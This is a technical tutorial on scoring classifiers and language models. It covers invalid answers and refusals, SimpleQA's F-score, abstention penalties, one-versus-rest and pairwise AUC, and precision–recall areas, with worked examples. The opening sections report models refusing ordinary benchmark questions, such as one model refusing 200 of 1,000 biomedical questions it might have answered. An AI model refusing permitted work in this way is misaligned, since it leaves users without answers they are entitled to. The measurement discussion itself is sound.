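Dropping invalid answers does little harm when there are few of them. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 refused 195 of 82,935 requests for a numerical rating and returned nothing for another 84. The analysis excludes these 279 cases, 0.34% of the total. In a classification task, excluding the same share could change accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point.

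Excluding refusals from the score can change a ranking when they are common. PubMedQA is a three-class test of biomedical research questions, answered yes, no or maybe. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 200 of the 1,000 questions. Its accuracy on the other 800 was 81.3%, compared with 71.7% to 76.6% for three other models, which almost never refused. If refusals are counted as wrong, Fable 5 scores about 65% and ranks last.

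The paper treats 81.3% as closer to Fable 5's capability. That may be right, but the rivals' figures cover all 1,000 questions, and the 200 that Fable 5 refused may be harder or easier than the rest. Fable 5 would have needed to get about 116 of those 200 right, or 58%, to match the best rival. A fairer test of capability would compare all four models on the 800 questions that Fable 5 answered. For someone who needs answers to all 1,000 questions, 65% is the relevant figure.

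*VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scores unreadable outputs as zero. The models judge Chinese social-media comments in a prescribed format, and the results table lists macro F1 beside the share of outputs that a program could parse. With no training on the task, InternLM3-8B has a macro F1 of 0.776 for harmful versus non-harmful, with 77.8% of its outputs parsed. Llama-3.1-8B has 0.614, with 86.6% parsed. If the failures and mistakes are spread evenly over the two classes, InternLM3 gets about 89% of its readable labels right and Llama about 66%. Macro F1 alone would therefore not reveal that InternLM3 mostly fails to follow the format, while Llama mostly chooses the wrong label.

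The two kinds of failure also matter in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), which audits a benchmark of scanned documents in 16 categories. The study gave four language models the text of 38,377 documents under each of three prompts and scored unreadable replies as errors. Mistral 7B gave an unreadable reply to at least one prompt on 2,771 documents. When Larson and Leach removed those documents, Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points on every prompt, from 57% to about 60% on the simplest one. For gpt-oss-20b, they removed only nine documents.

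Removing a document for all three prompts, even if only one failed, keeps the comparison between prompts fair. The removal did not change the order of Mistral's prompts, and the simplest prompt's lead over one with detailed category definitions grew from 2.4 to 2.9 points. The treatment of invalid answers here changed the scores but not the conclusion about prompts.

Another option is to multiply F1 by the share of valid outputs. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) does this in a test where models assign one or more of six categories to security threats in 5G networks. One small model had the highest ordinary F1 of all, 0.75, when it gave its single most likely output. But it produced valid outputs for only two of the six threats, so its penalised F1 was 0.25. Counting the missing categories as misses instead would give an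 F1 of 0.33.

The penalty is simple, but it ignores which class the invalid answers belong to. For labeller A, 2% of the answers are invalid, so the penalised macro F1 is 0.644 × 0.98 = 0.631. The penalty lowers A's score by 0.013, while counting the refusals as misses lowers it by 0.032. If the 20 refusals were on safe messages, the penalty would still lower the score by 0.013, but counting them as misses would lower it by only 0.004. When the classes differ in size, counting invalid answers as misses is the better rule because it counts each failure against the class where it occurred.

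In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) describe a much harsher rule for their four-class news classification test. An unreadable reply counts as a false positive and a false negative for every class. They call this equivalent to a random wrong prediction, but a wrong prediction adds only one false positive and one false negative in total. Under their rule, labeller A's macro F1 would be 0.560 instead of 0.612.

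Dwivedi and Soni's published scores can't have come from that rule. When the prompt contained no examples, their original program failed to read 39 of 200 replies from Llama 3.3 70B. If each failure counted against all four classes, macro F1 could be at most 0.51, even if the other 161 labels were all correct. They report 0.796, which is possible if each unreadable reply counts only as a miss for its gold class.

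### Refusals, invented labels and parsing errors

Either the model or the evaluator can cause an invalid answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports refusals and malformed outputs separately. When Claude Sonnet had to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, it refused 24.7% of the time and gave a malformed output another 22.4%. On a test of factual statements, it never refused, and under 1% of its outputs were malformed. From a combined failure rate of 47%, a developer could not tell whether to change the model or the output format, and here both seem to need attention.

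Refusals can also have different causes. When Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, removed the images from Japanese medical exam questions, GPT-5 models sometimes declined to answer. The researchers then made the models guess on those questions and concluded from the guesses that the models had been uncertain. Scoring these refusals as wrong therefore probably understates the models' knowledge only slightly. The same can't be assumed of Fable 5, which may have refused questions it could answer.

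A reply may also contain a valid-looking answer to a different question. In the study of cultural norms, GPT-5 sometimes declined to rate a behaviour for a particular society and offered a general estimate instead. The researchers did not count this estimate as a rating, but a program that searched each reply for any number on the scale would have counted it.

Invented labels are another borderline case. Larson and Leach tested the same models on 2,909 documents that belonged to none of the 16 categories, and offered "none of the above" as an option. Mistral often invented a label instead, such as "legal_document". Larson and Leach counted these labels as correct rejections, and they accounted for more than half of Mistral's rejections. In the main test, they counted any label outside the list as an error. Both decisions are reasonable, but they show that evaluators have to define "invalid"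 for each task.

Parsing had its largest effect in Dwivedi and Soni's work. With five examples in the prompt, their original program could not read 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies, and macro F1 was 0.256. A revised program failed on 2%, and macro F1 rose to 0.785. They say the original program missed labels inside longer sentences, and they quote a reply that ends in "World". But the code they print searches the whole reply for each class name, ignoring case, so it would have found "World". The reply also appears to be longer than the 20 tokens their settings allowed. The cause of the failures is therefore unclear, but they are a good reason to read a sample of the rejected replies before blaming the model.

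### Deliberate abstention and SimpleQA's F-score

Sometimes a model declines to answer because it does not know the answer, and an evaluator may want to reward that. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader is a three-class labeller, but the tested model does not predict these classes.

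SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly.

$$F=\frac{2}{\dfrac{c+i+n}{c}+\dfrac{c+i}{c}}=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

This is the formula for micro F1 with invalid answers, except that unattempted questions replace the invalid ones. Each share is flawed on its own, because a model can maximise the share of all questions it gets right by guessing every time, and it can get a perfect score on attempted questions by answering only one that it is sure of.

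The F-score falls between these extremes, but it still rewards a good deal of guessing. The cut-off is half the score, as with the F1 of a single class, so attempting one more question raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is greater than $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 0.60 therefore gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 30%.

Suppose a cautious model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 480 right. Its F-score is 960/1,600 = 0.60. A bolder model gives the same answers to those 600 questions, guesses on the other 400 and gets 120 of them right. Its F-score is 1,200/2,000, also 0.60, although it gives 400 wrong answers compared with the cautious model's 120.

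An evaluator who considers wrong answers worse than abstentions can penalize them directly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-k$, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. This cut-off is 50% for $k=1$ and 90% for $k=9$. With $k=1$, the cautious model averages 0.36 points per question and the bolder model averages 0.20.

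Penalties can also appear in the prompt. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice maths questions with no valid option. Models were told that this could happen and that choosing an option anyway would score −1. GPT-5-mini abstained on 85.6% of these questions and GPT-4.1-nano on 47.8%. Abstaining was the correct response to every question, so these figures are recall for abstention, and a model that always abstained would get 100%. To judge whether a model abstains at the right times, we also need its abstention rate on questions with a valid answer.

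## One-versus-rest AUC for three classes

The measures so far use only the labels a labeller gives. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the labeller's scores rank items. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic". Tutorial notes from the University of Bristol trace the name to signal detection theory, where ROC analysis modelled how well a receiver detects a signal in noise.

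### An ROC curve from six messages

The curve needs two classes, so take unsafe messages as positive and all others as negative. Suppose a labeller gives six messages the following scores for "unsafe":

| Message | Gold label | Score for "unsafe" | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Unsafe | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Borderline | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
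| 4 | Unsafe | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Safe | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Safe | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer chooses a cut-off and flags every message that scores at or above it. If the cut-off is above 0.90, the developer flags nothing, so recall and the false-positive rate are both zero. Lowering it to 0.90 flags message 1, one of the two unsafe messages, and recall rises to 0.50. Lowering it to 0.70 also flags message 2, one of the four negatives, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.25. The last two columns show both rates after each step.

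The ROC curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, moves up by 0.5 for each unsafe message and right by 0.25 for each of the others, and ends in the top right corner. The area under it is made up of four strips, each 0.25 wide. Two are 0.5 high and two are 1 high, so the AUC is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.

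### The area as a share of pairs

Each strip belongs to one negative message, and its height is the share of unsafe messages that score higher than that negative. The strip for message 3 is 0.50 high because message 1 scores higher than message 3 and message 4 does not. The total area of the strips is the average of these shares over all the negatives. It therefore equals the share of all pairs of one unsafe and one negative message in which the unsafe message scores higher.

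Counting the pairs gives the same answer. Two unsafe messages and four negatives form eight pairs. Message 1 wins all four of its pairs and message 4 wins two, so the share is 6/8 = 0.75. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{(\text{pairs that the positive wins}) + \tfrac12(\text{tied pairs})}{n_+\,n_-}$$

A tie counts as half a pair because the cut-off passes both messages at once, so the curve moves diagonally. If message 4 had scored 0.60, the same as message 3, the triangle under the diagonal would add 0.0625 to the area, and the AUC would be 0.8125, or 6.5 of the eight pairs.

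Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, demonstrate the result with one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans form 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, and the ratings tied in 310. Counting each tie as half gives (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 0.893. The area under the plotted curve, with straight lines between its points, is also 0.893. The result does not depend on how the scores are distributed.

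For large sets there is a quicker method than counting pairs. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, rank all the items from the lowest score to the highest and add up the ranks of one class. If $S$ is the sum for the positives and there are no ties,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{S - n_+(n_+ + 1)/2}{n_+\,n_-}$$

In the example, the unsafe messages have ranks 3 and 6, so $S$ is 9 and the AUC is (9 − 3)/8 = 0.75.

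### What 0.5 and 1.0 mean

An AUC of 1.0 means every positive item scores higher than every negative one. At 0.5, a random positive is as likely to score below a random negative as above it, which is what random scores give on average. A labeller that gives every item the same score also gets 0.5, because every pair ties. Below 0.5, positives tend to score lower than negatives, and reversing the scores would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7.

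No general scale separates good AUCs from bad ones between these values. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers, 0.8 might count as high in a field with strong predictors, and 0.6 in a field where prediction is harder. The AUC also depends on which cases are in the test set. Adding many harmless greetings to a moderation test would raise the AUC for unsafe messages if the labeller gives greetings low scores.

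AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the labeller halved all six scores in the example, its AUC would still be 0.75, but a developer using a cut-off of 0.5 would now flag nothing. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' scores are, warns that, for this reason, a badly calibrated classifier can have a high AUC.

### Three columns, three curves, one mean

With three classes, a labeller has to return three scores for each message, one per class. Treating each class in turn as positive and the other two as negative, and using the scores for that class, gives three ROC curves and three areas. Many papers report only the unweighted mean of the areas, which they call macro AUC or macro AUROC.

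Averaging one-versus-rest AUCs is also current practice for more than three classes. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) averages them over six diagnoses in each of three languages, then across the languages. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), a paper on detecting text that language models wrote or edited, averages them over four classes, with the stated aim of highlighting the smallest class.

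### What goes into each area

The unsafe class's "rest" contains safe and borderline messages, and the labeller may find one kind much easier to tell from unsafe messages than the other. Let $A_{i|j}$ be the AUC for class $i$ against class $j$ alone, using the scores for class $i$. If class $i$ has $n_i$ items out of $N$, they form $n_i(N-n_i)$ pairs with the rest. Of these, $n_in_j$ are pairs with class $j$, and the share of them in the right order is $A_{i|j}$. Adding up the correctly ordered pairs and dividing by the total gives

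$$\text{AUC}_i = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} n_i n_j A_{i|j}}{n_i(N-n_i)} = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_i}\,A_{i|j}$$

A class's one-versus-rest AUC is therefore the average of its AUCs against each other class, weighted by those classes' shares of the rest. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021) give this identity as part of a theorem in *Learning with Multiclass AUC*. It holds for the six messages. The unsafe messages rank above the safe messages in five of six pairs and above the borderline message in one of two, and 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.75.

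Labellers A and B return only hard labels, so suppose the moderation team also tries a labeller C that returns scores. On the "unsafe" column, C's AUC is 0.98 for unsafe against safe messages but only 0.65 for unsafe against borderline ones. The team's set has 800 safe and 150 borderline messages, so

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{800}{950}\times 0.98 + \frac{150}{950}\times 0.65 = 0.928$$

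With equal class sizes and the same scores from C, each comparison has a weight of one half and the AUC is 0.815. The original 0.928 mostly reflects C's success with the easy comparison, and largely hides that C is little better than guessing at separating unsafe messages from borderline ones. *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (Giudici, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes one-versus-rest areas for hiding how well a model separates particular pairs of classes.

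A rare positive class makes the AUC estimate noisier but does not shift it up or down. The weights in the identity depend only on the relative sizes of the other classes, and the positive class's prevalence cancels out. If half of the team's messages were unsafe and the other half kept the same ratio of safe to borderline, C's AUC for unsafe would still be 0.928. The identity therefore does not support a further objection from Giudici and colleagues, that comparing a rare class with everything else creates severe imbalance, which might bias the curve.

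scikit-learn's documentation has a small worked case. In scikit-learn's *Multiclass Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC)*, a classifier has to identify three species of iris from flower measurements, to which the developers added 800 columns of random noise to make the task harder. The AUC for *virginica* against the rest is 0.77. It lies between the AUCs for *virginica* against *versicolor* (0.64) and against *setosa* (0.90).

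The test set has 25 flowers of each species, so the two comparisons have equal weight, and the mean of 0.64 and 0.90 matches the *virginica* AUC of 0.77. The match need not be exact, because scikit-learn calculates each pairwise AUC from two score columns and averages the results, whereas the identity uses only the *virginica* column. If *setosa* flowers were eight times as common as *versicolor*, the AUC for *virginica* would be about 0.87.

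### Why the unweighted mean depends on class sizes

Taking an unweighted mean of the three areas does not remove the effect of class sizes, because each area already contains it. Suppose C's other comparisons are as follows:

| Positive class | AUC against each other class | Against the rest, original mix | Against the rest, equal classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | Borderline 0.87, unsafe 0.97 | 0.895 | 0.920 |
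| Borderline | Safe 0.84, unsafe 0.62 | 0.827 | 0.730 |
| Unsafe | Safe 0.98, borderline 0.65 | 0.928 | 0.815 |
| Mean | | 0.883 | 0.822 |

The mean falls by six points when the classes are equal in size. The area for safe messages rises, because most of their "rest" in the original set is borderline, the harder class to tell apart from safe. According to scikit-learn's reference page for *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score*, the function that calculates these areas, one-versus-rest AUC is sensitive to class imbalance even with the unweighted mean, since imbalance changes what each "rest" contains. One-versus-rest specificity changes with the class mix for the same reason.

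The identity shows how much each pair of classes contributes to the mean. The function can also weight the three areas by prevalence, which makes the contributions even less equal:

| Pair of classes | Equal classes | Original mix, unweighted mean | Original mix, weighted by prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe and borderline | 33.3% | 56.4% | 74.1% |
| Safe and unsafe | 33.3% | 36.4% | 24.2% |
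| Borderline and unsafe | 33.3% | 7.2% | 1.7% |

A labeller that separated safe messages perfectly from the other two classes could order borderline and unsafe messages at random and still get an unweighted mean AUC of 0.964. The unweighted mean gives a small class more influence than the prevalence-weighted mean does, as *Beyond the Final Actor* intends. But almost all of that influence comes from the one AUC in which the small class is the positive class, because in the other two it is only a small part of the rest.

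Class sizes can also decide which of two models has the higher mean. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the three classes make up 50%, 45% and 5% of the items. The first model's scores for class 1 are no better than chance at separating it from class 3, and its other comparisons are perfect. The second model has an AUC of 0.80 for class 1 against class 2, and its other comparisons are perfect. The first model's mean is 0.983 and the second's is 0.940 (the paper prints 0.933, which does not match its own formula). With equal class sizes, the means would be 0.917 and 0.967, so the second model would have the higher mean.

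Yang and colleagues conclude that the first model is bad and that one-versus-rest makes it look good. That is a little harsh, because a developer could still use the model's class 3 scores to separate classes 1 and 3 perfectly. But their general point is right, and it is why they prefer Hand and Till's pairwise measure, which weights every pair of classes equally.

### A perfect AUC with a recall of zero

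Suppose a labeller gives each of the 50 unsafe messages scores of 0.5 for safe, 0.2 for borderline and 0.3 for unsafe, and gives no other message more than 0.1 for unsafe. Every unsafe message then has a higher unsafe score than every other message, so the AUC for that class is 1.0. But each unsafe message scores highest for safe. If the hard label is the class with the highest score, the labeller labels all 50 messages safe, and its recall for unsafe is zero.

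The AUC compares different messages' scores within one column, while the label comes from comparing one message's scores across the three columns, so a model can do well on one comparison and poorly on the other. In this example, the team can raise recall to 1 with no false positives by labelling a message unsafe whenever its "unsafe" score is above 0.2. In general, a high AUC with poor recall suggests adjusting the cut-off before replacing the model, but the developer should choose the new cut-off using messages outside the test set.

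*MIRROR* (2026) describes a system that scores each radiology image separately for 14 findings and reports a finding if its score reaches 0.5. On 12,000 test studies, the system never reported 11 of the 14 findings, and its average recall was 0.019. For all 14 findings, the scores were still useful for ranking images with the finding above images without it. The paper therefore recommends choosing a separate cut-off for each finding on validation data, rather than using a larger model.

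The default cut-off can also be too low. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), a model judged the candidate answers on 200 arithmetic "menus" as true or false. The AUC of its scores was 0.985, but it judged every candidate correctly on only 88 menus, partly because a single wrong judgement makes the whole menu count as wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepted more than one answer on 55 of the 200 menus.

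With many classes, one-versus-rest AUCs can be close to 1 even when the labels are often wrong. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) reports a mean one-versus-rest AUC of 0.998 for handwritten letters and an accuracy of 92.5%. The lowest AUCs were for I (0.992) and L (0.992), which look alike. If the 26 letters are equally common, L makes up only 1/25 of the examples that I is compared with. An AUC of 0.9917 for I would then be possible even if its AUC against L alone were as low as 0.79.

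A three-class labeller can also have an accuracy of 1 and an AUC below 1. Suppose an unsafe message scores 0.30 for safe, 0.30 for borderline and 0.40 for unsafe, and a borderline message scores 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. Both get the right label, but the borderline message has the higher "unsafe" score, so this pair lowers the AUC for the unsafe class. This cannot happen with two classes whose probabilities add up to 1.

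### One harm score for three classes

Some labellers return a single number for each message, such as a harm score from 0 to 1. This number can order messages from safe to borderline to unsafe, but it does not work as a score for "borderline", because a high value indicates unsafe and a low value safe.

Suppose the order is perfect, so that every unsafe message has a higher harm score than every borderline message, and every borderline message has a higher one than every safe message. The AUC for unsafe is 1.0, and so is the AUC for safe if the evaluator reverses the score. For borderline against the rest, the borderline messages win all their pairs with safe messages and lose all their pairs with unsafe ones. The AUC is then just the number of safe messages divided by the number of safe and unsafe messages together:

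$$\frac{800}{850}=0.941 \text{ (original mix)},\qquad \frac{800}{1{,}600}=0.5 \text{ (equal classes)}$$

Neither figure measures how well the labeller recognises borderline messages. On a set with more unsafe than safe messages, the same perfect ordering would give an AUC below 0.5.

A worse labeller can get a higher AUC. If it cannot distinguish borderline from unsafe messages and gives them all the same score, each tied pair counts as one half, and its AUC for borderline rises from 0.941 to 0.971. If it wrongly scores every borderline message above every unsafe one, the AUC is 1.0.

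*ROC analysis in ordinal regression learning* (Waegeman, De Baets and Boullart, 2008) compares measures for models that rank ordered classes with a single score. One measure takes an AUC at each cut between neighbouring classes. For the moderation team, the first cut separates safe messages from borderline and unsafe ones, and the second separates safe and borderline messages from unsafe ones. A perfect ranking gets 1.0 at both cuts. With three classes, these are the one-versus-rest AUCs for safe and unsafe, so the evaluator only has to leave out the AUC for borderline. Both AUCs still depend on the class mix.

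Waegeman and colleagues' main measure is the chance that three items, one drawn at random from each class, have scores in the right order. Random scores get 1/6 on this measure, because three items can come in six orders, but 1/2 on AUC, so the two measures are not on the same scale.

To get a separate AUC for the borderline class, an evaluator could score each message by how close its harm score is to a midpoint chosen on other data.

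### An AUC of 0.8 and the share of correct labels

An AUC of 0.8 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. The share of correct labels depends on the cut-off and the class sizes as well. Hand and Till derive a formula that relates the two for two classes. Suppose the developer picks an item at random and uses its score as the cut-off. If $\pi$ is the share of positive items, the expected accuracy is

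$$\tfrac12\left(\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2\right)+2\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

With equal classes and an AUC of 0.8, a random cut-off gives an expected accuracy of 0.65. Even an AUC of 1.0 gives only 0.75, because a random cut-off is usually a poor one. A well-chosen cut-off does better. For example, if the classes are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.8 allows an accuracy of about 0.72.

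AUC and the expected accuracy at a random cut-off are further apart when the positive class is rare. If 5% of messages are unsafe and the AUC is 0.8, a random cut-off gives an expected accuracy of 0.53, while flagging no messages gives 0.95.

Two labellers with the same AUC can also produce very different numbers of false flags. Suppose the first labeller scores 60% of unsafe messages above every harmless or borderline message, and scores the other 40% no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. The second labeller scores every unsafe message below the top fifth of the harmless and borderline messages and above the remaining four-fifths, so its AUC is also 0.80. The team can find 60% of the unsafe messages with the first labeller without any false flags, but with the second it has to flag 190 harmless or borderline messages before it reaches an unsafe one.

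Hand and Till mention that when two ROC curves cross, each labeller is better at some cut-offs, which the area under the curve does not show. *Beyond the Final Actor* therefore also reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, averaged over the classes. For a team that can tolerate few false flags, that figure is more useful than the whole area.

### Stating the result in one sentence

It would be wrong to say that labeller C detects 92.8% of unsafe messages, or that 92.8% of its "unsafe" labels are correct. A correct sentence names the positive class and the score, says what the rest contains, and describes a comparison between two messages:

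In a test set of 800 safe, 150 borderline and 50 unsafe messages, the probability is 0.928 that a randomly chosen unsafe message has a higher "unsafe" score than a randomly chosen safe or borderline message, counting ties as half.

The mean of the three areas is 0.883. If we pick one of the three classes at random, then a random message from that class and another from the other two classes, this is the probability that the first message has the higher score for the chosen class.

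## Pairwise, pooled and precision–recall areas

A one-versus-rest AUC combines two comparisons, the class against each of the other two, weighted by how many items those two classes have in the test set. Hand and Till avoid this weighting by comparing two classes at a time, ignoring items of the third, and averaging the results. They call this average M.

### Comparing two classes at a time

Each pair of classes has two AUCs, one from each class's column of scores. M averages the two, then averages over the pairs. With $m$ classes, and with $A_{i|j}$ again for the AUC of class $i$ against class $j$ on the scores for class $i$,

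$$M=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{A_{i|j}+A_{j|i}}{2}$$

For labeller C, the calculation is:

| Pair | AUC on the first class's scores | AUC on the second class's scores | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe and borderline | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.855 |
| Safe and unsafe | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.975 |
| Borderline and unsafe | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.635 |
| M | | | 0.822 |

With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, each column is 1 minus the other, so both give the same AUC. With three classes, the AUCs can differ because the third class's probability varies between messages. Suppose a borderline message scores 0.60 for safe, 0.30 for borderline and 0.10 for unsafe, and an unsafe message scores 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The "unsafe" column ranks the two messages correctly, but the "borderline" column wrongly gives the unsafe message the higher score.

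Hand and Till average the two directions because the numbering of the classes is arbitrary, so neither direction has priority. But a moderation team that acts only on the "unsafe" scores should look at the direction that uses those scores, which gives 0.65. The messages can also be ranked by the unsafe score divided by the sum of the unsafe and borderline scores. This ratio is 0.25 for the borderline message above and 0.58 for the unsafe one, so it ranks them correctly. It also gives the same AUC whichever class is treated as positive.

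M does not depend on class sizes, because every AUC in it compares a random item of one class with a random item of another. C's M is 0.822 on the team's original messages and on the set with equal classes, while its mean one-versus-rest AUC is 0.883 on the first and 0.822 on the second. Yang and colleagues prove that the two measures are always equal when the classes are equally common. In scikit-learn's iris example, both are 0.78. (The page describes one-versus-one as training a separate classifier for each pair, but its code takes all the scores from a single three-class model, as M does.)

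### What M can hide

A labeller that separates safe messages perfectly from the other two classes, but orders borderline and unsafe messages at random, has an M of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.833. That is higher than C's 0.822, although C is better than chance on every pair. Since there are only three pairs, an evaluator can report all three pairwise areas next to M.

M also tends to rise with the number of classes. Hand and Till calculate it for classes whose scores follow bell curves of the same width, spaced evenly along a scale. If neighbouring curves are one standard deviation apart, their formula gives 0.76 for two classes, 0.81 for three and 0.88 for five. Neighbouring classes are equally hard to tell apart in all three cases, but with more classes, a larger share of pairs are far apart and easy to distinguish. An M of 0.85 is therefore generally more impressive on a three-class task than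 on a five-class task.

M and the one-versus-rest mean can rank models differently. In the example from Yang and colleagues in the previous section, the first model has the higher one-versus-rest mean (0.983 to 0.940), but the second has the higher M (0.967 to 0.917). The first model loses 0.5 on one comparison (class 1 against class 3), and the second loses 0.2 on another (class 1 against class 2). M weights the two comparisons equally, so the second model scores higher. The one-versus-rest mean weights the first comparison by the size of class 3 and the second by the size of class 2, so the first model scores higher whenever class 2 is more than 2.5 times as common as class 3. Here it is nine times as common. M is the better guide if class 3 matters as much as class 2 despite being smaller, which is usually true of a class like "unsafe".

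### Pooled AUC and a labeller that knows nothing

A third option, called micro-averaged AUC, pools all the scores into one list. Each message contributes three entries, one per class. The entry for its gold class is positive and the other two are negative. The pooled AUC is the chance that a random positive entry has a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half.

Suppose a labeller gives every message the same scores, 0.80 for safe, 0.15 for borderline and 0.05 for unsafe. These are the prevalences, and the labeller has not looked at the messages. The 1,000 messages produce 1,000 positive and 2,000 negative entries:

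| Score | Positive entries | Negative entries |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.80 (safe) | 800 | 200 |
| 0.15 (borderline) | 150 | 850 |
| 0.05 (unsafe) | 50 | 950 |

The 800 positives at the top outscore the 1,800 negatives in the lower two rows, and the 150 positives in the middle outscore the 950 negatives at the bottom. That makes 1,582,500 wins. Within each row the entries tie, which adds 160,000 + 127,500 + 47,500 = 335,000 ties. The pooled AUC is

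$$\frac{1{,}582{,}500+\tfrac12\times 335{,}000}{1{,}000\times 2{,}000}=0.875$$

Within any one column, all the scores are equal, so each one-versus-rest AUC is 0.5 and so is their mean. M is also 0.5.

For general prevalences, the same count simplifies to the prevalence of the largest class plus half the prevalence of the second largest, which here is 0.80 + 0.075 = 0.875. The scores only need to be in the same order as the prevalences. For the SemEval task on politicians' answers, a labeller that always gives ambivalent the highest score, clear reply the next and clear non-reply the lowest would get a pooled AUC of 0.80 on the public test set and 0.67 on the final evaluation set. A pooled AUC of 0.80 would therefore be no evidence of skill on the public test set, but would suggest some skill on the final evaluation set.

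If the constant labeller recognised every unsafe message with certainty but still gave all other messages the same three scores, its M would rise from 0.5 to 0.833 and its mean one-versus-rest AUC from 0.5 to 0.718. Its pooled AUC would rise only from 0.875 to 0.929.

This is hard to reconcile with scikit-learn's guide, which calls micro-averaging "preferable over macro-averaging" when classes are highly imbalanced. The same page later warns that the majority class can dominate a micro average, and recommends macro-averaging when small classes should count as much as large ones. The advice therefore cannot mean that pooling protects small classes or tests more fairly whether the model can tell the classes apart.

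The advice does make sense for someone who wants a figure for the test set as it stands, with common classes counting for more, as they do in accuracy. Pooling also tests whether scores for different classes are on a common scale, which M and the one-versus-rest mean do not. A common scale matters if a program applies one cut-off to all three columns or a reviewer works through a single list of suggested labels, most confident first. Even then, the evaluator should report the constant labeller's score alongside the model's.

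Papers define micro AUC differently. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) compares scores only within a single class's column, and its micro-AUC appears to be the mean of the class AUCs weighted by prevalence. That mean is 0.886 for labeller C. It is 0.5 for the constant labeller, so knowing the class mix does not raise it, even though 80% of its weight goes to the "safe" column. Giudici and colleagues describe micro AUC as a mean that gives more weight to the most accurate classes, which fits neither version.

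### The area under the precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve uses the same cut-offs as the ROC curve but plots precision against recall. The usual estimate of the area under it is average precision, which takes the precision at each cut-off and weights it by the rise in recall at that step:

$$\text{average precision}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

In the six-message example, the unsafe messages ranked first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 with the cut-off at the first unsafe message and 2/4 with it at the second, and recall rises by 0.5 each time, so average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The AUC was also 0.75, but only by coincidence. With ten copies of each of the four other messages, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the second unsafe message would rank 22nd. Precision there would be 2/22, and average precision would fall to 0.545.

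A labeller that ranks messages at random has a precision close to the prevalence at every cut-off, so the baseline for average precision is the prevalence, not 0.5. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that the expected average precision of a random ranking is slightly higher than the prevalence in a finite set. For 100 positives and 100 negatives, it is 0.512.

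For the moderation team, the baselines are 0.80 for safe, 0.15 for borderline and 0.05 for unsafe. An average precision of 0.82 for safe is therefore barely better than guessing, while 0.50 for unsafe is ten times the baseline. The baseline for the unweighted mean over three classes is always 1/3, because the prevalences add up to 1. *KIGNet* (2025), a paper on sorting particle-collision data into ten balanced classes, gives the corresponding baseline as about 0.1.

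### Should it replace ROC AUC for rare classes?

Many authors recommend the precision–recall area when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, support this with a simulated classifier that finds half of the positives at a false-positive rate of 0.16. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it finds 500 positives and wrongly flags 160 negatives, so about three-quarters of the cases it flags are positive. With 10,000 negatives, it wrongly flags 1,600, and the share falls to about a quarter. The ROC curve is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that curve could easily miss the difference.

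They also tested software that searches a worm's genome for a certain kind of gene, using a set with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but a precision–recall area of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and a precision–recall area of 0.106. Someone who can check only the top candidates in the laboratory would probably do better with MiRFinder, despite its lower AUC.

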